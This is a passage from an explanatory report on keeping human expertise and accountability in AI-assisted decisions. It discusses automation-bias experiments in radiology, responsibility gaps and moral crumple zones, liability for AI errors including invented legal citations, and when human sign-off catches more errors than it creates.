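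If AI-free sessions were limited to low-risk patients, few patients would be worse off, but doctors would get little practice at finding polyps. The experienced Norwegian doctors, for example, found a polyp in only 6% of patients with inflammatory bowel disease.

### Practising without the risk

Hospitals can avoid most of the harm from practice without AI by keeping the practice separate from patient care, or by letting the doctor see the AI's output before she acts.

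| Method | What the doctor practises | Risk to current patients | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-free session | The whole task | They lose whatever the AI would have added | Hard to justify where AI clearly helps |
| Simulator | Handling instruments and rare emergencies | None | Expensive, and the doctor expects trouble |
| Archived cases | Recognising and interpreting abnormalities | None | Somebody else has already gathered the evidence |
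| Delayed AI output | Deciding about a real patient | Small, if she considers the output before acting | Takes longer, and she knows that a check will follow |

Simulators suit skills that people rarely need but must be able to use immediately, such as finishing an operation by hand after a robot fails. Surgeons can't practise this on real patients, because no hospital would stop a robot halfway through an operation for training. For the same reason, the FAA requires pilots to practise the most dangerous manoeuvres in a simulator.

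Archived cases are better for frequent practice, since a radiologist can read old scans at her own desk. They cover less of the skill in colonoscopy, because a doctor watching a recording can practise spotting polyps but can't steer the camera behind a fold of the bowel where one might be hidden.

With delayed output, the doctor commits to a reading before she sees the AI's, as trainees do with the attempt-first tools. This works best when the hospital can wait a few minutes before acting, as it can with most scans. The hospital also gets a record of what she would have decided alone. This record grows much faster than one from occasional AI-free sessions because it can include every scan she reads.

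Withholding the AI's output until the doctor has made her own judgement is awkward in colonoscopy, because the AI marks polyps while the camera is moving. A hospital could have the system hide its marks until the doctor finished inspecting a section of the bowel, then show her anything she had missed. She would have to go back and find it, which would lengthen the procedure and might be uncomfortable for the patient.

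A doctor's first opinion may also differ from what she would decide without AI. Doctors in Poland may have looked less carefully because AI would soon be back, and doctors may do the same when AI is about to check their reading. A radiologist could enter a hasty guess and wait for the AI's answer. The hospital could discourage this by giving her regular feedback on her first readings, and by withholding the AI's output altogether on some archived scans that she can't tell apart from her current patients' scans. If she did much worse on those, her first opinions would be a poor guide to how she would cope without AI.

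## Accountability: who answers when an AI-assisted decision goes wrong

A radiologist may take more care over a reading if she expects to have to explain it. Accountability rules are partly meant to encourage this care, but they can also make her defensive or punish her for a failure she could not have prevented.

### Five kinds of responsibility

Suppose an AI marks a mammogram as normal, a radiologist agrees, and the woman turns out to have cancer. People who ask who was responsible may mean any of five things:

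- **Causal responsibility:** whose actions, or which machine's output, contributed to the harm.
- **Blame:** who deserves criticism because they could and should have acted differently.
- **Answerability:** who has to explain the decision to people entitled to question it.
- **Legal liability:** who must pay compensation or face punishment by a court.
- **Professional discipline:** whether a licensing body should restrict, suspend or retrain someone.

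When an AI tool contributes to a radiologist missing a cancer, different parties can be responsible in different ways. The AI's output helped cause the missed diagnosis, but nobody can sensibly blame software. If the cancer was too faint for any reader to see, the radiologist is not to blame either, though she may still have to explain her reading. The hospital may have to pay for an employee's mistake even if its managers did nothing wrong. A licensing board can discipline a doctor who signed a report without looking at the scan, even if the patient was healthy and has no claim.

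A person can also be answerable for a decision without being able to explain it. In *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, Hill (2026) describes an analyst who writes a careful assessment, an AI system that summarises it accurately, a manager who turns the summary into a briefing and an executive who approves the recommendation. Each step is done competently, yet a crucial caveat may disappear, which Hill calls "qualification attrition". In a hospital, software might turn a borderline score into the label "normal", and the doctor who signed the report would not know that the case had been close. Hill's account is theoretical and includes no data on how often this happens.

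### Responsibility gaps

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which a learning machine causes harm that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted or controlled. It would then be unfair to blame either of them. Wood and Rebera describe how such a gap could open. A security system wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a guard who checks the video prevents any harm. If engineers built the same software into a weapon that selected and attacked its own targets out of radio range, nobody could stop it, and its users might not have known that it could make that mistake.

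The Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, comes close to a real case of an AI-assisted decision going wrong. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) explains that when a technician quickly typed a certain incorrect series of commands, the machine delivered radiation but displayed an error suggesting that it had not, so technicians gave further doses. Six known accidents involved massive overdoses, and the technicians could have learnt of the fault only from patients who felt pain. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum used the accidents to illustrate the "problem of many hands", because so many programmers and executives had worked on the machine that it was hard to say which of them was responsible.

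The accountability gap was only partial. Investigators traced the overdoses to the software, and patients sued the manufacturer. Because the machine did not learn, its engineers could in principle have found the fault by testing. The case shows that a company can be liable even when nobody can identify an individual to blame.

A true gap in responsibility may also be rarer than it seems, because somebody decided to use a system whose errors nobody could predict. If that decision was reckless, whoever made it deserves blame. If it was reasonable and everyone took proper precautions, perhaps nobody does, just as nobody may be to blame when a patient dies from a rare side effect of a correctly prescribed drug. The patient's family still needs an explanation and perhaps compensation, but a hospital can provide both without blaming anyone.

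### Moral crumple zones

The opposite failure is to blame someone who had little control. Elish, an anthropologist, calls a human operator in this position a "moral crumple zone". The operator absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Her examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident mainly to human error. But the operators made their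 disastrous mistake because the information in the control room was false. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident.

Elish shows how official rules can create a crumple zone in advance. US regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If it hands over in an emergency and the pilot fails to cope, the autopilot has met its standard, so only the pilot is left to blame. A developer of medical AI could do something similar by stating that a doctor must review every output, so that any error the doctor missed would count as the doctor's.

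Blame is harder to assign for the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in Arizona in March 2018. The car's software failed to recognise the woman, who was walking her bicycle across the road. Uber's system had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time. The safety driver was looking down, and police believed she was streaming a television show. Prosecutors charged her but not Uber, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She could have prevented the death by watching the road, so she deserves some of the blame. But Uber had given her a job that people do badly, staring at a road for hours in case the software failed.

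Elish chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they do not show how common crumple zones are. She gives the Therac-25 as a counterexample because investigators had months to trace the fault before the public heard about it. She thinks crumple zones are more likely straight after a highly publicised accident, when the operator's actions are easier to see than the designers'.

### Does having to answer improve decisions?

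Psychologists have tested whether people decide better when they must justify themselves. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research and asked when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse. Philip Tetlock gave a blunt summary in an interview with Beck (2017), published as *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*: most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. It helps when people:

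- know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves
- do not know what their audience wants to hear
- respect the audience, and believe it to be well informed and interested in accuracy
- are under no pressure to defend something they have already said or done.

The conditions matter because there are easier ways to satisfy an audience than thinking harder. People who know what their audience believes can simply agree with it. People who have already committed themselves tend to look for reasons they were right. People who can do neither have to anticipate reasonable objections, so they examine their own reasoning. Tetlock calls this "preemptive self-criticism".

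A monthly meeting where radiologists explain some of their doubtful readings to respected colleagues could meet these conditions, provided that nobody knew in advance which reading the colleagues favoured. A lawsuit meets few of them. It begins long after the radiologist has made her decision, when she has every reason to defend it. She also knows beforehand which mistakes are likely to lead to one, since patients sue over missed cancers far more readily than over unnecessary tests.

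People may respond less well to accountability at work than in laboratories. *Do the Right Thing* (1999) simulated a meeting about an advertisement, using staff from real advertising agencies. Accountability sometimes led the staff to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

#### Answering for the method or the result

In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers advised US intelligence agencies on whether to judge analysts by how they reason or by whether they turn out to be right. Judging results is unfair to people who reason well but are unlucky, and it invites manipulation. When the food company Heinz paid managers bonuses only if earnings rose each year, some adjusted shipment dates to make profits grow smoothly. But judging how people reason can turn into a ritual in which they spend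 their effort on looking rigorous.

A hospital that judged a radiologist only by results would punish her for missing a cancer that nobody could have seen. If it judged only her method, she might tick a box to say that she had considered the AI's output and think no more about it. Tetlock and Mellers point out that organisations can combine the two approaches. A hospital could compare her readings with later diagnoses and ask colleagues who do not know the outcomes to review the reasons she recorded.

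Tetlock and Mellers also raise the possibility that pressure changes which mistakes people make without making them any better at the task. Suppose radiologists give each scan a suspicion score and recall every woman above a cut-off. The scores of healthy women and of women with cancer form two overlapping bell curves, whose centres are two standard deviations apart. A reader who fears blame for missed cancers can lower her cut-off from 1.5 standard deviations above the healthy average to 1. A reader who becomes more skilled moves the curves apart, here to 2.5 standard deviations. In 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer, the results are:

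| Reader | Cancers found | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Original reader | 41 | 664 |
| Same skill, more afraid of missing a cancer | 50 | 1,577 |
| More skill, original cut-off | 50 | 664 |

An employer that counted only cancers found would see the same improvement whether accountability had made its radiologists better or merely more cautious. To tell the difference, it would also have to count the healthy women they recalled for further tests.

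#### Accountability and automation bias

Linda Skitka, a psychologist, and Kathleen Mosier, who studied pilots for the US space agency NASA, ran the classic research on accountability and automation in the 1990s. They first measured how often people make errors when they use an automated aid, in an experiment Skitka describes in *Automation*. Eighty students did a simplified flying task with 100 events that needed a response, and half of them had an automated aid. The aid failed to announce six of the events, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Six other times, the aid gave an instruction that contradicted instruments the students knew to be accurate, and they followed it an average of 3.92 times. Students with the aid still made more correct responses overall, about 89 compared with 84.

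Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick tested accountability in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation bias errors than those who did not expect to justify anything. Being accountable for another part of the task did not reduce errors in the same way. So an employer that holds staff accountable for speed should not expect them to check the machine more carefully.

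The result was less clear for professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits, and found that telling them they were accountable made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable did better. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports the same pattern among students and commercial pilots. Those who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or careful people may be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots may also already feel so responsible that being told they are accountable has little effect.

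In another experiment, 52 students had to tell friends from enemies in a simulated battle, with help from an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. According to *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but holding students accountable removed the difference. This suggests that accountability helps most when the machine is unreliable, though the sample is too small to be conclusive.

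Researchers know much less about accountability and today's AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that automation bias seems to vary with accountability, the task and the design of the software. It describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort.

Rewarding people for accuracy is not enough to prevent over-reliance on AI. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes experiments that rewarded accuracy, yet participants with AI advice almost stopped declining to answer. NeuronFeed's *AI advice eliminates human willingness to say I don't know, study finds* reports that participants given the advice, which was wrong by design, answered more questions but were right only about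 a third as often. Participants did not have to explain their answers, so the experiments do not show whether having to give reasons would have made them more careful.

A study in India addresses that question more directly. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, its trial registry entry, describes an experiment in which people forecast demand for a product, with or without an AI tool. The experiment separately varies how much people trust the tool and whether they are accountable for its errors. The study began in October 2025, is due to end in December 2027 and has no published results.

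#### Signing by name

Company auditing provides evidence from outside the laboratory. Several countries have required the partner in charge of an audit to sign the report personally, or have published the partner's name, hoping to make partners more careful.

*Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement PartnerIgnature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) found that audits improved in Britain after the rule took effect around 2009. Companies' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings, and auditors expressed reservations more often. Audit fees also rose, which suggests that the extra care cost money. However, the rule began during a financial crisis, which makes its effect hard to isolate.

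Two other studies found no benefit. Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014), in *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate*, found no evidence that a similar Dutch rule had improved audits. Since 2017, US audit firms have had to name the partner in a public form, though the partner does not have to sign the report personally. Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, compared companies affected by the US rule with others and found no clear improvement in audit quality.

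Partners already answered to their firms, regulators and courts before these rules, so publishing their names may have added little. The same would be true of a doctor whose name already appears on every report. A signature is more likely to change behaviour where nobody could otherwise tell who made the decision.

### What liability rewards

Legal liability gives people a reason to avoid whatever courts punish. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked more than 1,300 US adults to act as jurors. Each read about a radiologist whose patient was suing over a missed brain bleed or lung cancer. In some versions the radiologist used no AI, in others the AI also missed the abnormality, and in others the AI found it but the radiologist disagreed.

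| Share who sided with the patient | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50% | 64% |
| AI found it, radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist looked worse if she had disagreed with an AI that turned out to be right. Agreeing with an AI that turned out to be wrong did not clearly protect her, since the small differences between the first two rows could easily be due to chance. In the brain-bleed case, the penalty for disagreeing shrank when participants learnt how often the AI raised false alarms.

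These results suggest that AI could add to the pressure to practise defensive medicine. If a radiologist wrongly dismisses an AI flag, the patient's lawyer can show the jury that the AI detected the cancer and the radiologist ignored it. Radiologists therefore have a reason to recall patients even when they are almost sure the flag is a false alarm.

Liability puts less pressure on a radiologist to defer to the AI when it calls a scan normal but she suspects cancer. She still has reason to act, because juries did not clearly excuse a doctor who had missed a cancer along with the AI. Liability would therefore probably make radiologists defer more to the AI's warnings than to its reassurances. Patients would have more needless tests, and radiologists would get less practice at recognising false warnings, a judgement hospitals still need them to make.

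Real trials differ from the experiment in ways that could weaken the effect. The participants read a short summary and did not deliberate with other jurors, hear from expert witnesses or listen to the radiologist. Most malpractice claims also never reach a jury. But doctors respond to fear of liability as well as to court decisions, and a hospital's lawyers might tell them to follow the AI regardless of what juries would decide.

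Hospitals could reduce the pressure on radiologists to follow the AI by having them record why they dismiss a flag and by tracking how often those dismissals are right. A radiologist accused of ignoring the AI could then show, for example, that 98 of the last 100 flags she dismissed were false alarms. If the records showed that she was usually wrong, they would support the patient's case instead.

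#### Lawyers and invented cases

Courts have had to decide who is responsible when lawyers file documents citing cases that AI made up. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawsuit against an airline. Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for research, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the resulting filing without checking the cases, several of which did not exist. In June 2023 the judge ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to the real judges whose names appeared on the invented decisions. He saw nothing wrong with using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

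He punished them partly because they kept defending the cases after the court had asked whether those cases existed. Tetlock would expect this of people who have to answer for something they have already done.

It was easy to hold LoDuca, the lawyer who signed, responsible because he could have prevented the harm by taking a few minutes to look up the cases in a legal database. A radiologist has no database in which to look up whether a shadow is cancer. The sanctions therefore support a rule that people should answer for AI's mistakes when they could easily have caught them, but give little support to the broader idea that a professional should always answer for them.

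Fines have not stopped lawyers from citing cases invented by AI. A public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed several hundred court cases worldwide involving AI-invented material by the end of 2025. Lawyers might have filed even more invented cases without the fines, but some judges no longer think fines are enough. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, in July 2025, a federal judge in Alabama wrote that fines were not deterring lawyers. She publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar for possible discipline, but she did not punish their firm. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California case that year, a court-appointed official instead ordered two law firms to pay about $31,000 and punished no individual lawyer.

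Whether the penalty falls on the lawyer or her firm affects who takes precautions. A lawyer who fears for her career will check her own citations. A firm that has to pay may buy software that checks every citation, or give junior lawyers more time. Neither penalty necessarily makes anyone a better lawyer, because confirming that a case exists takes no legal skill. Someone still needs legal skill to tell whether a real case supports the argument.

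### Practitioner, deployer or developer

Economists who study law often recommend placing liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. With AI, who that is depends on the kind of error.

| Who pays | What they can do about errors | What they would probably invest in |
|---|---|---|
| Practitioner | Notice an error in the case in front of them | Their own caution, and perhaps their own skill |
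| Deployer | Choose the system, set workloads, train staff and track results | Whatever reduces claims most cheaply, including training |
| Developer | Correct a fault for every customer at once | Better AI, warnings and limits on its use |

Who has to compensate patients affects whether a hospital has a financial reason to maintain its doctors' skills. Suppose a hospital could spend £400,000 a year on training and practice without AI that would prevent £600,000 of harm to patients. If the hospital has to compensate the patients, the programme saves it £200,000. If only the doctors or the developer have to pay, the hospital has no financial reason to run the programme. The doctors could study in their own time, but they cannot reduce their workload or see how the AI performs across thousands of patients.

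Suppose a developer could spend £1 million to correct a fault that causes £100,000 of harm at each of 50 hospitals. No single hospital would gain by paying for the correction, but a developer liable for the full £5 million would. Making deployers pay for all the harm would therefore leave some of the cheapest precautions untaken.

If the hospital and the developer each paid half of every claim, the £400,000 training programme would save the hospital only £300,000, so the hospital would not run it. A court can avoid this by asking what each of them should have done. If the hospital had to pay for all the harm caused by neglecting a worthwhile precaution, taking the precaution would be cheaper. But the court then has to work out what training or testing was worthwhile, and a patient may struggle to prove that the hospital or the developer fell short.

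Employers often have to compensate people harmed by an employee's negligence, so a hospital may already have to pay for a doctor's error. Contracts can shift the cost again. A large developer may insist that hospitals accept liability for its errors, and a small clinic may have little choice but to agree. But a developer can also accept liability to win customers. The company behind IDx-DR, an autonomous system that screens for diabetic eye disease, has taken responsibility for the system's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance. That makes sense because the clinic's staff do not interpret the images and could not catch an error.

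When AI assists a doctor, the deployer seems best placed to bear most of the liability, because it decides how much time doctors have, whether they practise without AI and whether anyone checks their results. Doctors should still answer for carelessness within their control, such as signing a report on a scan they have not opened. Developers should answer for faults that proper testing would have revealed.

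Even so, liability rewards a deployer for preventing claims, whether or not that preserves expertise. If AI alone led to fewer claims than AI and a doctor together, a liable hospital would have a reason to remove the doctor. It would keep doctors who could work without AI only if it expected claims from patients harmed when the AI failed. No patient in 2040 could sue a hospital for training too few radiologists in 2026, so liability cannot correct the shortage of training that arises when employers hope to hire people trained elsewhere.

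Compensation also doesn't give the patient the explanation she is owed under the answerability claim. A hospital could pay for the mistake and separately require the doctor who made the decision to explain it to the patient and a panel of colleagues. The doctor would then have less reason to defend herself than in a lawsuit, and would need to understand the scan well enough to answer their questions.

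## Human sign-off: what it takes to catch errors

A hospital that lets AI read scans may still require a radiologist to approve every result. This rule protects patients only if the radiologist catches enough of the AI's errors without overturning too many of its correct readings.

### Sign-off, monitoring, audit and appeal

Under human sign-off, if the AI marks a mammogram as normal, the hospital doesn't tell the woman so until a radiologist agrees. Three other checks let decisions take effect without waiting for anyone:

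- **Monitoring:** someone watches the system as it runs and can step in.
- **Audit:** someone later examines a batch of decisions for errors and patterns.
- **Appeal:** a person affected by a decision asks for someone to look at it again.

A person who reviews each case before signing off can stop an error before it does harm, but can miss a failure that would be obvious across thousands of cases. Clinicians missed such a failure in the sepsis model that predicted little better than guessing. Appeals depend on the affected person knowing that something is wrong. Loan applicants know when a bank has refused them, but a woman whose cancer the hospital missed has no reason to complain until she falls ill.

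### What a reviewer needs

Approval is more than a formality only if the reviewer has:

- **competence:** she could recognise a wrong answer
- **information:** she sees the evidence as well as the AI's conclusion
- **time:** she can examine the evidence before the next case arrives
- **authority to refuse:** she can reject the answer without being penalised, and the organisation acts on her refusal
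- **an independent view:** she has formed her own opinion without relying on the AI's answer.

To catch errors, a reviewer needs time, relevant skill, evidence to check the AI's answer against, and the freedom to refuse it. Lacking any one of these can make the others useless. A clinic assistant who photographs retinas may have plenty of time to review the AI's diagnoses, but she can't read a retina. A specialist who sees only the AI's conclusion has nothing to check it against. If approving takes one click and refusing takes a form and a call from a manager, a busy reviewer will refuse less often than she should. Sign-off under such conditions mainly determines who gets blamed for errors and does little to catch them.

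Authority is the easiest of these to write into a rule, but it doesn't ensure an independent view. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, cites research in which people relied too heavily on software even though they kept the formal power to decide. One remedy Ji mentions is a "cognitive forcing function", a software feature that makes people think before they accept the software's answer. For example, the software could hide the AI's output until a radiologist has recorded her own reading.

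### When the AI is wrong

In the best-known experiment on this problem, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that an AI system had suggested a category for each scan. The suggestions were correct for the first ten scans, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and deliberately wrong for 12 of the other 40.

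| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers misread more than half of the scans that the system had labelled wrongly. Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow the system when it rated a scan as more suspicious than it was.

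The figures probably overstate the danger in a real clinic. The researchers made up the suggestions, which were wrong far more often than a commercial system's would be. No patient depended on the ratings. A reader could also choose the wrong category and still make the right decision about further tests. The table compares right advice with wrong advice, so it doesn't show how the same readers would have rated those scans without advice.

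A smaller study that Sánchez reviews does make that comparison. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the fall may not carry over to ordinary screening. Still, the result suggests that a missing prompt can mislead a reader as much as a false one.

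It is less clear whether long experience protects people from false warnings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans for bulging blood vessels, with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both with and without AI. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the study is weak evidence that experts are immune. But together with the mammography results, it supports the view that sign-off needs people who could do the work themselves.

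#### Training and warnings

One possible solution is to teach doctors about AI's weaknesses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

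Doctors who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3–19.7). That gap is an average that includes three cases with sound advice. If the sound advice helped both groups equally, the loss on the three cases with flawed advice was about 28 points. Using the AI was optional, but about 70% of the doctors did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

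The trial shows that doctors can still be misled by bad advice after taking the course. Because every participant had taken it, the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

Warnings about particular cases may work better. A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, with errors planted in three of the recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light signal showing how three other AI models rated each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations. The signal can help a reviewer decide where to spend her time, but it would falsely reassure her if the other models made the same mistake, as they might if a patient's notes were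 wrong.

The form of an explanation matters too. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports on a 2026 study by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in which radiologists did best when the AI set out its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when it listed possible diagnoses instead, even though doctors are used to such lists. Perhaps a faulty step in an argument is easier to spot than an error in a plausible list.

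In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Dratsch suggests showing readers the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. His mammography experiment tested none of these.

### People and AI together

Experiments that plant errors measure how often reviewers miss them, but reviewers can also improve on a machine's answers or change correct ones to wrong ones. To find out which effect is larger, researchers have to compare a person using AI with the person alone and with the AI alone.

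*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. It expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's contribution, much as a reviewer does under sign-off.

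The result depended on who was better at the task. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
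| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The birdwatchers could tell which of the AI's answers looked wrong, while the people reading hotel reviews mostly couldn't. This is a problem for sign-off because organisations have the most reason to adopt AI where it outperforms their staff, which is also where a reviewer is most likely to make the results worse. The trial in which doctors using GPT-4 scored well below GPT-4 alone fits this pattern.

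Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same researchers, covers generative AI and draws on 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that included a score for the AI working alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong.

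Both analyses may overstate the shortfall a little. In a small experiment, luck partly determines whether the person or the AI scores higher, so using the higher score as the standard makes it slightly too high. The averages also weight all errors on a task equally and obscure large differences between experiments.

In the newer analysis, human-AI combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. That is only a correlation, and the earlier analysis found just three experiments that had assigned the parts in advance. But it's a reason to doubt that rechecking everything the AI has done is the best use of a person's time.

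### When approvals outrun attention

Reviewers usually have time to think in experiments, but they may not at work. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had signed off more than 300,000 refusals to pay over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer program checked whether Cigna considered each test or treatment acceptable for the patient's diagnosis, and doctors approved the resulting refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Cigna replied that the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anybody care.

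The program matched codes and was much simpler than today's AI, but the same arithmetic would apply to a better one. Doctors would need 100 hours to give 300,000 approvals at 1.2 seconds each, and 25,000 hours at five minutes each. An insurer that bought the program to save doctors' time would lose most of that saving if the doctors reviewed the cases properly.

Reviewers can also become overloaded without anyone intending it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer got accepted. The researchers had records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

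The company reached its target after ten months. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines of code to 61.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
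| A review in which a person wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This is what one would expect if reviewers had a fixed amount of attention and approved the remaining pull requests just to get through them, though they may also have read the code and found nothing that needed a comment.

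Quality did not visibly decline. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the human reviews that disappeared had been catching little, or the automated reviews replaced them well. The damage may also not have appeared yet, and He and colleagues could not measure security holes or code that would be hard to maintain years later. They therefore rule out only a sudden drop in quality.

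AI may leave some code changes unexamined while making others slower to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study by Duma and colleagues in which many AI-written pull requests received no review. It also cites Zhong and colleagues, who analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code.

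Radiologists have also come to reject AI findings less often. Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists who used AI to look for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, on more than 100,000 scans. They rejected 30% of the clots that the AI reported at first and 12% by the second year, while the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled. They may have learnt that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking as carefully. Patient deaths did not change, which is reassuring, but death rates are too crude a measure to reveal most diagnostic errors.

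### When review does more good than harm

A reviewer improves accuracy only if she corrects more errors than she creates. Let *e* be the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that she catches and corrects, and *f* the share of correct answers that she wrongly overturns. Review then reduces the number of errors if:

*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

Suppose an AI decides 10,000 cases and gets 400 (4%) wrong. A reviewer who wrongly overturns 2% of the 9,600 correct answers creates 192 new errors. If she catches 46% of the AI's errors, about the rate at which the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment resisted wrong suggestions, she corrects 184, leaving eight more errors than the AI made alone. If she catches 80%, she corrects 320, leaving 128 fewer.

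Even then, the benefit may require a lot of reviewers' time. At two minutes a case, 10,000 reviews take 333 hours, or about 2.6 hours per net error avoided.

As AI improves, a reviewer has fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to spoil. If she still wrongly overturns 2% of correct answers, the results for 10,000 cases are:

| AI's error rate | Share of errors she must catch to break even | Change in errors if she catches 80% |
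|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 620 fewer |
| 4% | 48% | 128 fewer |
| 2% | 98% | 36 more |
| 1% | Impossible | 118 more |

If the AI gets 1% of answers wrong, a reviewer who catches every error but wrongly overturns 2% of correct answers will correct 100 errors in 10,000 answers and create 198. Reviewers may well overturn fewer answers as they learn that the AI is reliable. If this reviewer wrongly overturned only 0.2% of correct answers, she would need to catch just 20% of the errors to correct as many as she created. But the habit of agreeing could also make her miss more errors.

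A hospital therefore has to measure both rates. It can estimate how many errors a reviewer catches by adding cases with known mistakes to her queue and removing them before anyone acts on them. It can find out how many correct answers she wrongly overturns by asking a panel to re-examine the decisions she overturned, without telling the panel which answer came from the AI.

#### When some errors cost more

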